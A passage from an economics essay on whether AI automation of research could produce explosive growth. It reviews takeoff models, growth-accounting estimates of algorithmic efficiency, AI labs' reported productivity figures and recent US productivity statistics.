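Output diverges after about five years. If statisticians measured AI labour perfectly and subtracted its contribution, TFP growth would be only 1.6 per cent two years after the shock, the same as the official US figure for 2024. Almost all of the acceleration in output comes from more AI labour and ordinary capital, and a β_A of 3.1 keeps general technology from improving much faster. If statisticians left AI labour out of the inputs, its contribution would go into the residual and TFP growth would jump immediately.

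The real accounts would fall in between, since they include chips and some software as capital but probably miss much of the improvement in AI models. A sceptic who cites flat TFP growth against this model therefore needs to show that the accounts would have left AI's contribution in the residual. Output growth is better evidence, because a rise from 3 to 10 per cent would be obvious within a few quarters, and there has been no such rise in the US.

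### Why the condition gives no date

As in the one-sector model, the ratio λ/β determines whether growth explodes but not how fast. (The formula above sets λ at one, so only β appears in it.) In the reconstruction above, halving λ while keeping every λ/β the same doubles the time to the explosion. That time is roughly five years with λ at one, 13 years with λ at 0.4, and more than 35 years with λ at 0.14, the value that Epoch AI uses for both software and chips.

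Davidson and colleagues note that output may take many decades to diverge if the sum is only slightly above one. The date also depends on the starting growth rates of software and chips, which do not appear in the condition.

The equations also assume that the loops operate continuously, with each advance immediately available for further research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a singularity is harder to reach than recent models inspired by economics suggest, because the time needed to go round the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. For example, a study of 635 factory projects that Epoch AI cites found that new chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. An explosion that depends on new chips can't double output every month while factories take nearly that long. The objection is weaker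 for software, which can improve without a new factory, though training a new model also takes time.

Physical limits would eventually stop growth in any case. Epoch AI assumes that software efficiency can improve by a factor of 10,000 and chips by a factor of 100,000, and calls the software limit highly speculative. Improving at 70 per cent a year, software efficiency would reach its limit in about 17 years, even without acceleration. Infinite output in the models is best read as a period of very fast growth followed by a slowdown.

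### Bottlenecks against advancing automation

All the thresholds so far assume that σ is one. Under this assumption, human tasks never become a bottleneck, however much AI labour the economy accumulates. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong simplification and regard bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI.

If σ is below one, weak links restrain growth as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model. AI's share of costs falls as AI labour becomes plentiful, so each further one per cent of AI labour adds less, an effect Davidson and colleagues call endogenous dampening. For example, the automated share f might stay at 20 per cent while the correct weight for the explosion condition falls to 10 per cent and then to 1 per cent. An economy could therefore satisfy the condition when AI arrives but no longer satisfy it a year later.

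New automation has the opposite effect, because each task AI takes over adds to its share of costs. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In the standard task model, AI's share of costs stays constant when the ratio of automated to human tasks, f/(1 − f), grows at 1 − σ times the growth rate of AI labour per worker.

| Growth of AI labour per worker | Required annual rise in f/(1 − f), σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.6 |
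|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7% | 4% |
| Doubling every year | 62% | 32% |
| Tenfold every year | Fivefold | 2.5-fold |

ChatGPT's estimates for Jones and Tonetti imply that this ratio, for all machines, rose about 3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. If AI labour grows tenfold a year, automation would have to be faster than ever before to keep AI's weight constant, and it would have to keep speeding up as growth accelerated.

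If AI did most but not all of chip research, its weight there could fall to 20 per cent before the chip term alone dropped below one. Once no human tasks remain in a sector, dampening stops there. The finding therefore weakens the claim that bottlenecks make an explosion impossible, but it leaves open whether automation will be fast enough, and the historical record gives little reason to assume it will be. A forecast would need data on how quickly AI takes over new tasks in each sector. For much of software research, only the AI companies could supply that data.

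### Two models with dates attached

The explosion condition is too recent and too general to have produced a forecast whose date has passed. Two earlier models with similar mechanisms yielded more specific predictions about timing.

In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, his model combines Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework for forecasting AI with macroeconomic models of automation such as Aghion and colleagues'. Davidson's best guess is that the step from 20 to 100 per cent requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In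 the median simulation, the step takes three years. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

If effective compute grew tenfold each year, as the trends in computing power and algorithms above imply, it would rise by a factor of 10,000 in four years. The median simulation needs a factor of about 22 a year. The comparison is loose, because the report refers to the largest training run and the trend covers the whole stock of chips, but the inputs have grown at a rate of the right order of magnitude. GDP and TFP data can't yet disprove the forecast, because the three years begin only when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. There is no agreed way to measure when that happens, and firms may take years to adopt a system that is already capable enough.

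Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025) gives an explicit path for world output. Investment buys computing power, more computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. A hypothetical planner who knows that all tasks will eventually be automated chooses how much to invest. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the default settings give world growth of 23 per cent in 2027 and optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025.

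The model's investment figure never matched actual investment. Epoch AI estimates that major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, so the model's planner would have had to increase spending more than a hundredfold in a year. The date for the model's 23 per cent growth figure hasn't arrived yet, but US output growth was still below 3 per cent in 2025, and world growth would have to rise from around 3 per cent to 23 per cent almost immediately. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the 23 per cent figure extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI presents the simulations as conditional on their assumptions rather than as its forecasts.

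GATE grows this fast with σ at about 0.6 because it automates tasks quickly, starting from roughly 10 per cent. If AI labour were abundant in the automated tasks and workers moved freely into the others, raising the share from 10 to 30 per cent would increase output by about half, even without more ordinary capital. Spread over two years, that is more than 20 per cent a year. The speed of automation depends on the planner's enormous investment. Slow growth in 2025 and 2026 is therefore poor evidence about the effect of 30 per cent automation, but better evidence against the assumption that investors would pay for automation at that speed.

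Epoch AI's researchers added three obstacles to GATE to see whether it would give more moderate results. They reduced the private return on research, made investors uncertain whether full automation is possible, and prevented workers from moving out of automated tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks. The first two together reduce initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. An error in the model seems more likely, because GATE assumes that software can replace people in physical work without robots, and investors know that it can't.

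GATE also holds TFP constant. In the model, statisticians would measure zero TFP growth in an economy growing 23 per cent a year if they counted AI workers as labour. If they counted only human workers, and ordinary capital grew 10 per cent a year, they would measure TFP growth of about 19 per cent.

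## Growth accounting inside AI research

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear in AI research long before it appears in national output. Researchers look for it there using growth accounting, the method statisticians apply to whole economies. They measure how much AI systems have improved, subtract the part that extra inputs explain, and attribute the rest to better technology.

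### Efficiency as a residual

The main input is training compute, the quantity of calculation that goes into building a model. Call it T, and let C be some index of what the model can do. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency, so twice the efficiency is worth as much as twice the compute. Nobody observes A directly. Researchers calculate it as C/T, and Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to the Solow residual. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, better algorithms account for about 42 per cent of the combined growth (in logarithms) and larger training runs for the rest.

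Estimates of the residual depend on what researchers hold fixed. Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli collect the main ones. Most concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

| What stays fixed | Period | Efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Language models' performance after pretraining | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| The prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 model | 2019–2026 | 2.5 times |
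| Accuracy at classifying images | From 2012 | 2.5 times |
| Score on a science test, counting the compute to run a model | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times |
| Capability, counting every stage of development | Recent years | 3.5 or 10 times |
| Pretraining performance, without gains that depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1 times |

The first estimate has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over 11 years, but a factor of 2,700 of that came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. A developer whose compute never grew would have gained only a factor of 2.6.

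An extreme case from Cunningham and colleagues' appendix shows why this matters. Suppose capability (C) equals compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of algorithms (A) and compute. If algorithms stay ahead of compute, capability is T², and the residual C/T is T. If compute quadruples every year, so does measured efficiency, and it stops improving when compute stops growing. A residual from a period of rapid scaling is therefore weak evidence about what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for optimism about fixed compute. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs, and a developer short of compute would look for different ones.

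The most direct test would be to see whether the residual has accelerated since AI began writing much of the code, but companies have disclosed too little about training compute since 2024 for outsiders to run it.

### Cunningham and colleagues' threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to produce an acceleration. They explain A with the idea production function, in which research input R now has three parts: human researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute, which runs the AI systems that help with research. They weight the growth of each part by its share of research spending, as in growth accounting.

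Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research input, and more research input improves algorithms. Measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite of many benchmark results, they get the condition

(λ/β) × (rise in R from one ECI point) × (ECI points gained per unit of log efficiency) > 1

When this condition holds, algorithmic progress accelerates even if the number of researchers and the stock of compute stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Otherwise, progress slows unless outside inputs keep growing.

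They set λ/β at one, because efficiency, staff numbers and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute, and assume that efficiency raises scores in the same way. The condition then requires each ECI point to raise research input by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and at 15 per cent a point this doubles research input too, which exactly offsets the greater difficulty of finding the next idea.

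The evidence on the middle term is thin. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching 15 per cent a point over the same range would require an almost twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be strengthening.

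They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes engineers' work, and one estimate puts researchers' pay at only a third of the cost of developing a model. Weighting the gain by that third gives about 3 per cent per point.

A second method gives a similar answer. Older estimates imply that a one-point improvement is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of research spending gives the effect on total research input. To reach the threshold, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on inference if the figure is 30 per cent, and slightly more than the whole budget if it is 15 per cent. No company publishes how much of its research budget goes to inference.

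The conclusion is less secure in the other direction, because λ/β depends on the disputed residual.

| Efficiency gain a year | λ/β | Required rise in R per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9 per cent figure is already above the threshold under the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that a strong loop was not running throughout 2025, but much weaker evidence about the autumn of 2026.

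A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar pattern when it set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

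### Efficiency and capability

ECI scores combine two kinds of improvement that Tadepalli separates, efficiency and capability. In his model, efficiency is research output per unit of inference compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the automated share f. He shows that if compute and human staff are fixed, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

Efficiency alone runs into the usual weak links. Capability alone fails for a less familiar reason. A fixed stock of chips at a fixed efficiency runs a fixed number of artificial researchers, and giving them more kinds of work spreads the same workforce more thinly. The two conditions are

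growth of efficiency / growth of research input > 1

shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input) > 1

Tadepalli measures efficiency growth by averaging four of the estimates in the first table, which gives a continuous rate of 0.92 a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, so the first ratio is 1.07. He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to software and sets σ at 0.61, which gives a second ratio of 3.45.

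Neither ratio is robust. Leaving out Gundlach's low estimate of scale-independent progress raises the efficiency ratio to 1.26, while counting experimental compute as a research input lowers it to 0.8. The 60 per cent figure rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour gives about 30 per cent, which lowers the capability ratio to 1.4. Also using Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 lowers it below one.

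When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. He puts more weight on his findings that efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80 per cent of draws and that knowing how fast it improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. But the model leaves out experimental compute, which might be the real bottleneck.

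His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether today's models already sustain an acceleration. He asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if efficiency and automation kept responding to research as they have so far, which could happen even if today's models don't yet sustain an acceleration.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly distinguishes gains in efficiency from gains in intelligence. Many models define A as computational efficiency, and he prefers the term "efficiency explosion" for these because they describe a growing number of artificial workers whose intelligence stays the same. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli's model also leaves out gains in intelligence. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing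 research directions, the improvement would appear in the model only as greater efficiency.

Ord also gives a reason to distrust the time horizon as a measure of capability. The time horizon behaves rather like the average time a machine runs before it fails, so it goes to infinity as a system approaches perfect reliability on one kind of task, even if the system still cannot do other kinds of work. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

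### After full automation

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what would happen if AI did all the research. The familiar condition for an explosion then applies, which is that r, the return to cumulative research, exceeds one. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three branches of AI research, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

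That timing looks fast for most of the range. If λ is one and efficiency initially triples each year, the one-sector growth formula gives 1.7 years when r is 1.9, but almost five years when r is 1.2. A jump in research effort at the moment of automation would shorten both times.

Other factors might well hinder a software-driven explosion. Chan and colleagues accept that one looks impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and they find the evidence on this mixed. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace, although AI systems can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they agree that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold, but they expect newer systems to come close.

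Training runs are a further obstacle because they can take three months or more, and Ord calculates how such delays affect the feedback. Suppose each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build and raises the level of AI from A to A + A². Starting from 1, successive generations reach 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. In the continuous equation with the same numbers, A becomes infinite by the end of the first generation.

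A can reach infinity only if generations shorten fast enough. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it much more likely that the time per generation has a minimum. Growth would then speed up until generations reached that minimum, continue at a high but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

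Growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent would therefore not show that A was heading for infinity. Ord suggests that companies report how long each generation takes. Whether A is heading for infinity matters less to anyone worried about the economic effects, since a rise from 6 to 1,806 in two generations would be disruptive either way.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research, which Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues compile.

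| Measure | Reported value | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of Anthropic's approved code | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Counts code, not progress |
| Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 | Task list and individual ratings unpublished |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More lines need not mean more research |
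| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity gain | About 4-fold in April 2026 | Self-assessment |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding assistants | Up 100-fold in six months | Gives a ratio but no level |

OpenAI's figure is a growth rate without a level, which can be misleading. The final share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the share six months earlier was at most 1 per cent and may have been far less.

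Anthropic's 26 per cent is the closest measure of f. According to Tadepalli, the company divides its model development into 378 kinds of task and weights each by the staff time spent on it. In his model, if AI did 26 per cent of the work in unlimited quantities and people moved to the rest, research input would rise by a factor of (1/0.74)^(1/(1 − σ)). This ceiling is 2.2 with σ at 0.61, and 1.5 with σ at 0.3. Staff had reported a fourfold gain several months earlier, well above either ceiling. Some of the difference could come from AI's help with tasks that people still lead, which the 26 per cent excludes, but the comparison supports Cunningham and colleagues' suspicion that staff overestimate their gains.

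Outside estimates are lower. Technical workers told METR in 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and in METR's early 2025 experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers down. None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Research could speed up less than coding, because experiments and training runs take time and a company can spend the time it saves on lower-value work.

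### From one sector to national TFP

How large would a real acceleration inside the AI industry have to be before it showed up in national productivity? The economist Charles Hulten proved the standard rule in 1978. Take one sector and ask why the value of its output changed, at constant prices. Part of the change comes from extra labour and capital, part from extra inputs bought from other sectors, and the rest from productivity:

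change in output = sales × productivity growth + cost of extra labour and capital + cost of extra purchased inputs

Now add up all the sectors. Every purchased input is some other sector's output, so subtracting these inputs from both sides leaves the change in final output, or GDP, on the left. Dividing by GDP turns the labour and capital terms into the share-weighted contributions that growth accounting subtracts. What remains is

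national TFP growth = sum over sectors of (sales / GDP) × productivity growth

The weight is a sector's total sales, including sales to other firms, because a cheaper input lets its buyers produce more as well.

Suppose sales of AI services equal 1 per cent of GDP, about $300 billion a year in the United States, and the true productivity of those services doubles in a year. The same workers and chips then produce services worth another 1 per cent of GDP at the old prices, so national TFP rises by about one point. If the price halves as output doubles, a price index that allows for the change during the year gives a rise of 0.7 points, as calculated earlier.

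Hulten's rule is exact only for small changes. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI services and everything else is 0.3, the doubling adds about 0.55 points and the sector's share of spending falls to 0.6 per cent. The next doubling adds only about 0.35 points. The sector's weight can then grow only through new automation, which is a gain in capability rather than efficiency.

The weight has been growing, since Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. This makes national TFP growth hard to interpret. Suppose the sector's productivity triples every year, and its sales start at 0.1 per cent of GDP and also triple as a share of GDP each year. The sector contributes 0.1 points to TFP growth in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 1.0 in the third. National TFP growth accelerates sharply even though AI progress is steady. If the pace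 of AI progress instead doubled in the first year, so that productivity rose ninefold, national TFP growth would be only 0.1 points higher, too little to notice.

The calculation also depends on the price index. The compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, but Tadepalli cites price falls of ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the task. The price falls also reflect better chips and changes in profit margins. With sales at 1 per cent of GDP, that range implies contributions of 2.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

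If statisticians miss part of a price fall, measured national TFP omits the corresponding gain on sales to households. Nordhaus noted that it still includes the gain on sales to other firms, provided that statisticians measure those firms' output properly.

A company that uses its own model for research doesn't sell the model's work, so that work has no weight of its own in the rule. National accounts value most in-house research at cost, so a team that produces twice as many ideas on the same budget is recorded as producing the same amount. A laboratory's efficiency could therefore rise a hundredfold, and national TFP would not change until the company sold something better or cheaper as a result.

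Even then, the gain might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think the capabilities that improve algorithms will probably accelerate before the broader ones that raise output elsewhere, because computers can quickly check the results of work on algorithms. They also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

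## The US productivity record since 2019 and what it excludes

US productivity growth has picked up modestly since 2019. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, TFP growth in the private nonfarm business sector rose from 0.6 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019 to 1.0 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while labour productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent. Faster TFP growth accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.7-point rise in labour productivity growth, and faster growth in capital per hour for about 0.15 points. Rounding could explain the rest.

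The US productivity record since 2019 does not look like a takeoff, but several takeoff models predict only small changes in TFP growth for the first few years, and the annual figures vary so much that a small change is hard to see. Whether the record excludes a model depends on the size of the change it predicts, the noise in the data and the number of years since the change began.

### The official figures and their revisions

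The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics has two series titled *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, both dated March 2026. One gives TFP growth by year, and the other gives labour productivity growth.

| Year | Labour productivity growth (%) | TFP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| 2023 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

In 2021 TFP grew almost twice as fast as labour productivity. Hours worked rose 5.5 per cent as the economy reopened, while capital grew only 2.2 per cent, so capital per hour fell. Many of the returning workers were also young or less educated. Output per hour still rose, leaving a large residual that is counted as TFP growth.

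The size of the recent improvement depends on the starting year. Labour productivity grew 2.5 per cent a year over 2023–25, one percentage point faster than in 2007–19. Including 2022 lowers the average to 1.5 per cent, and the improvement disappears. For TFP, including 2022 lowers the average from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Neither starting year is ideal, because the 2022 decline partly reversed the surge of 2021, and growth over the next three years was partly a recovery from that decline. A comparison that starts in 2019, before the pandemic, is safer.

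Statisticians calculate output per hour from data on spending and income, prices, and hours, all of which are prone to error and revision, as Klein (2026) points out in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*. Revisions to the quarterly figures can be large. In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put labour productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent. Less than three weeks later the estimate was 1.8 per cent, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025*. The Bureau cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, according to Quartz (2026), and in November it raised its estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. Because these figures express each quarter's growth as an annual rate, a one-point revision to a single quarter changes growth over the whole year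 by only a quarter of a point.

Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the newest quarter, but was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to ANI's report on the Bureau's preliminary data of 5 November. The four-quarter figure implies that growth in the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 averaged about 1.35 per cent, somewhat more than the estimates available in June.

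In November the Bureau also raised its estimates of annual labour productivity growth to 3.2 per cent for 2024 and 2.3 per cent for 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. The March estimates were 3.0 and 2.1 per cent. The TFP figures in the table predate this revision. TFP growth should rise by about 0.2 points in each year if the revision reflects higher output, or about 0.12 points if it reflects fewer hours. The Bureau has revised TFP growth by similar amounts before. Its estimates for 2023 and 2024 were both 0.2 points lower in its 2025 release, *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs in the private nonfarm business*, than a year later.

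The 2025 TFP figure is also provisional because the Bureau calculates capital input for the latest year from six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90. A shift within business equipment from, say, lorries to servers does not yet count as growth in capital input. The detailed data could therefore raise measured capital growth and lower TFP growth.

### Correcting for utilisation

Suppose a firm's orders rise 3 per cent and its existing staff fill them by working faster. Output rises 3 per cent with no change in measured inputs, so TFP rises 3 per cent too, although the firm's technology is the same as before. The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series tries to remove such effects. It calculates utilisation with income shares as weights:

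utilisation growth = s × growth of capital's workweek + (1 − s) × growth of workers' effort

utilisation-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − utilisation growth

Effort can't be observed directly, so the method, which Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball published in 2006, infers it from hours per worker. A firm that needs more output quickly will usually lengthen the working week, push its staff harder and run its machines for longer, because relying on just one of these gets expensive. If firms adjust all three together, changes in hours per worker roughly track changes in effort and machine use. The method estimates the size of this relationship from past data for each industry.

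In the 10 August 2026 vintage of the data, total factor productivity (TFP) grew 1.1 per cent over the four quarters to mid-2026, while utilisation-adjusted TFP fell 0.42 per cent.

| Annual rate (%) | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Utilisation | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The last two columns show a fall of about 1 per cent in six months, which is more likely to be noise than a real decline in US technology. Firms may also have been putting work into new systems that the accounts miss.

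The utilisation adjustment averaged 1.5 percentage points over the four quarters, more than TFP growth before the adjustment. If the method overstated the rise in utilisation by one point, adjusted TFP grew about 0.6 per cent instead of falling. Such an error is possible because hours per worker can change for reasons unrelated to effort, such as a change in the number of part-time jobs. The method also relies on the past relationship between hours and machine use, which may be a poor guide to data centres because they employ few people and can run their chips harder without anyone working longer.

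Utilisation can't rise indefinitely. Over a decade or more its ups and downs should roughly cancel, so adjusted and unadjusted TFP should grow at similar rates. The adjustment is most useful over periods of a few years, when a boom or recession can distort TFP, but errors in it also matter most then.

The August vintage predates the November revisions to output. If the extra 0.7 points of labour productivity growth in the second quarter carried over in full to adjusted TFP, its four-quarter fall would be about 0.25 per cent instead of 0.42 per cent.

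The longer record is less erratic. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, calculates that output per hour in the business sector grew 2.5 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, a percentage point faster than in 2005–22. More capital and higher utilisation contributed 1.3 points, nearly double their earlier contribution. Adjusted TFP grew 0.7 per cent a year, compared with 0.5 per cent in 2005–22 and 2 per cent in the boom of 1996–2004. Most of the recent improvement in labour productivity therefore came from more capital and more intensive use of existing inputs. The improvement also looks larger than it would from 2019, because Li's period starts just after productivity fell in 2022.

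### Has a high-growth period begun?

*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), a San Francisco Fed letter by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, models the economy as switching between long periods of high and low productivity growth. It uses past growth rates to calculate the probability that the economy was in a high-growth period in any given quarter. For the end of 2025, the probability is 57 per cent based on labour productivity but only 21 per cent based on utilisation-adjusted TFP. Musalem's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026) reports that St. Louis Fed staff used a different version of the method and got 25 per cent for the first quarter of 2026.

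Abdelrahman and Foerster find some encouragement in the 1990s. Labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP around mid-1996, before the high-growth period became obvious, and it has done much the same recently. When they run their model on data ending in 1997, both probabilities are rising. The one based on labour productivity is higher, but neither is close to certainty. Economists in 1997 had even less to go on, because the letter uses data that were revised later.

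This comparison shows that an uncertain reading is compatible with an early boom, but it is weak evidence that a boom has started. Labour productivity grows faster than TFP whenever firms invest heavily, even when the investment disappoints, and a single precedent can't show how often that happens. The letter's probabilities also leave out the weak first half of 2026. Including it would probably lower the probability based on TFP, while the November revisions might raise the probability based on labour productivity.

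Even if the economy were certainly in a high-growth period, that would be little evidence for or against explosive growth. Adjusted TFP grew 2 per cent a year in the boom that the letter uses as its example. A model with only two growth rates can't represent growth that keeps accelerating, though it would presumably classify the early years of a takeoff as high growth.

Forecasters' past mistakes also suggest caution. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) notes that between 1997 and 2001 the Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year projection of productivity growth from 1.15 to 2.7 per cent. Professional forecasters had raised their expectation to 2.5 per cent by 2004, just as the boom was ending, but growth over the following decade was 1.3 per cent. In the 1970s, according to a speech published by the New York Fed, the Council of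 Economic Advisers gradually lowered its estimates of trend growth, then cut them sharply in 1979, many years after the slowdown began. John Williams, the New York Fed's president, told the same audience that "real-time identification of structural change is extraordinarily difficult", as quoted in Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026).

Long averages lengthen the delay. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (2026), the president of the San Francisco Fed uses a chart of ten-year average labour productivity growth to compare AI with electrification and the internet, and says AI's impact doesn't yet look as large. On this chart, a permanent one-percentage-point rise in growth adds only 0.1 points after one year and takes ten years to appear in full. The chart is fair evidence against the claim that AI has already outdone electrification, but it can show little about a change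 that began in 2024.

### How much of the pickup is due to AI?

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. Most of the recent pickup seems to predate the spread of generative AI, and most firms use the technology lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues still expect large and persistent effects in time.

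Li looks for AI's influence by comparing industries. Census surveys show that adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. If AI were driving the pickup, these industries should contribute more to productivity growth than they did before the pandemic. Only professional services clearly do. Four industries are too few for a firm conclusion, and output in education and finance is hard to measure, but the result does not support the view that AI caused most of the pickup.

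Recent productivity growth also has ordinary explanations. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low, and that temporary employment has fallen sharply. Both raise average output per hour even if no worker becomes more productive. The gap between output growth and employment growth, which many people cite as a sign of AI's effects, isn't unusual. It has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

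Investment in data centres raises labour productivity through capital deepening, but its effect on total capital was still small in the middle of 2026. In the San Francisco Fed's series, capital input grew at an annual rate of 3.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2.9 per cent in the previous three quarters. Capital has a weight of 0.38, so the extra 0.3 percentage points add only about 0.1 points to output growth.

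### What the models predict for TFP

Rearranging the formula for β when growth isn't steady shows how TFP growth responds to a change in research input:

growth of g = λ × (growth of R) − β × g

With λ at one and β at 3.1, TFP growth stays at 1.3 per cent a year if research input grows 4 per cent a year. If research input across the whole economy suddenly doubled and then resumed its 4 per cent growth, TFP growth would double at once to 2.6 per cent, then slowly fall back as ideas got harder to find. If research input instead started to grow 10 per cent a year, TFP growth would still be 1.3 per cent at first and would reach only 1.5 per cent after three years.

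Actual TFP would respond later, because firms take time to adopt new ideas. The table below shows growth if adoption is immediate and if it lags by five years on average, with some ideas spreading much faster than others.

| Change in research input | TFP growth after 3 years | With lag | After 5 years | With lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles once | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
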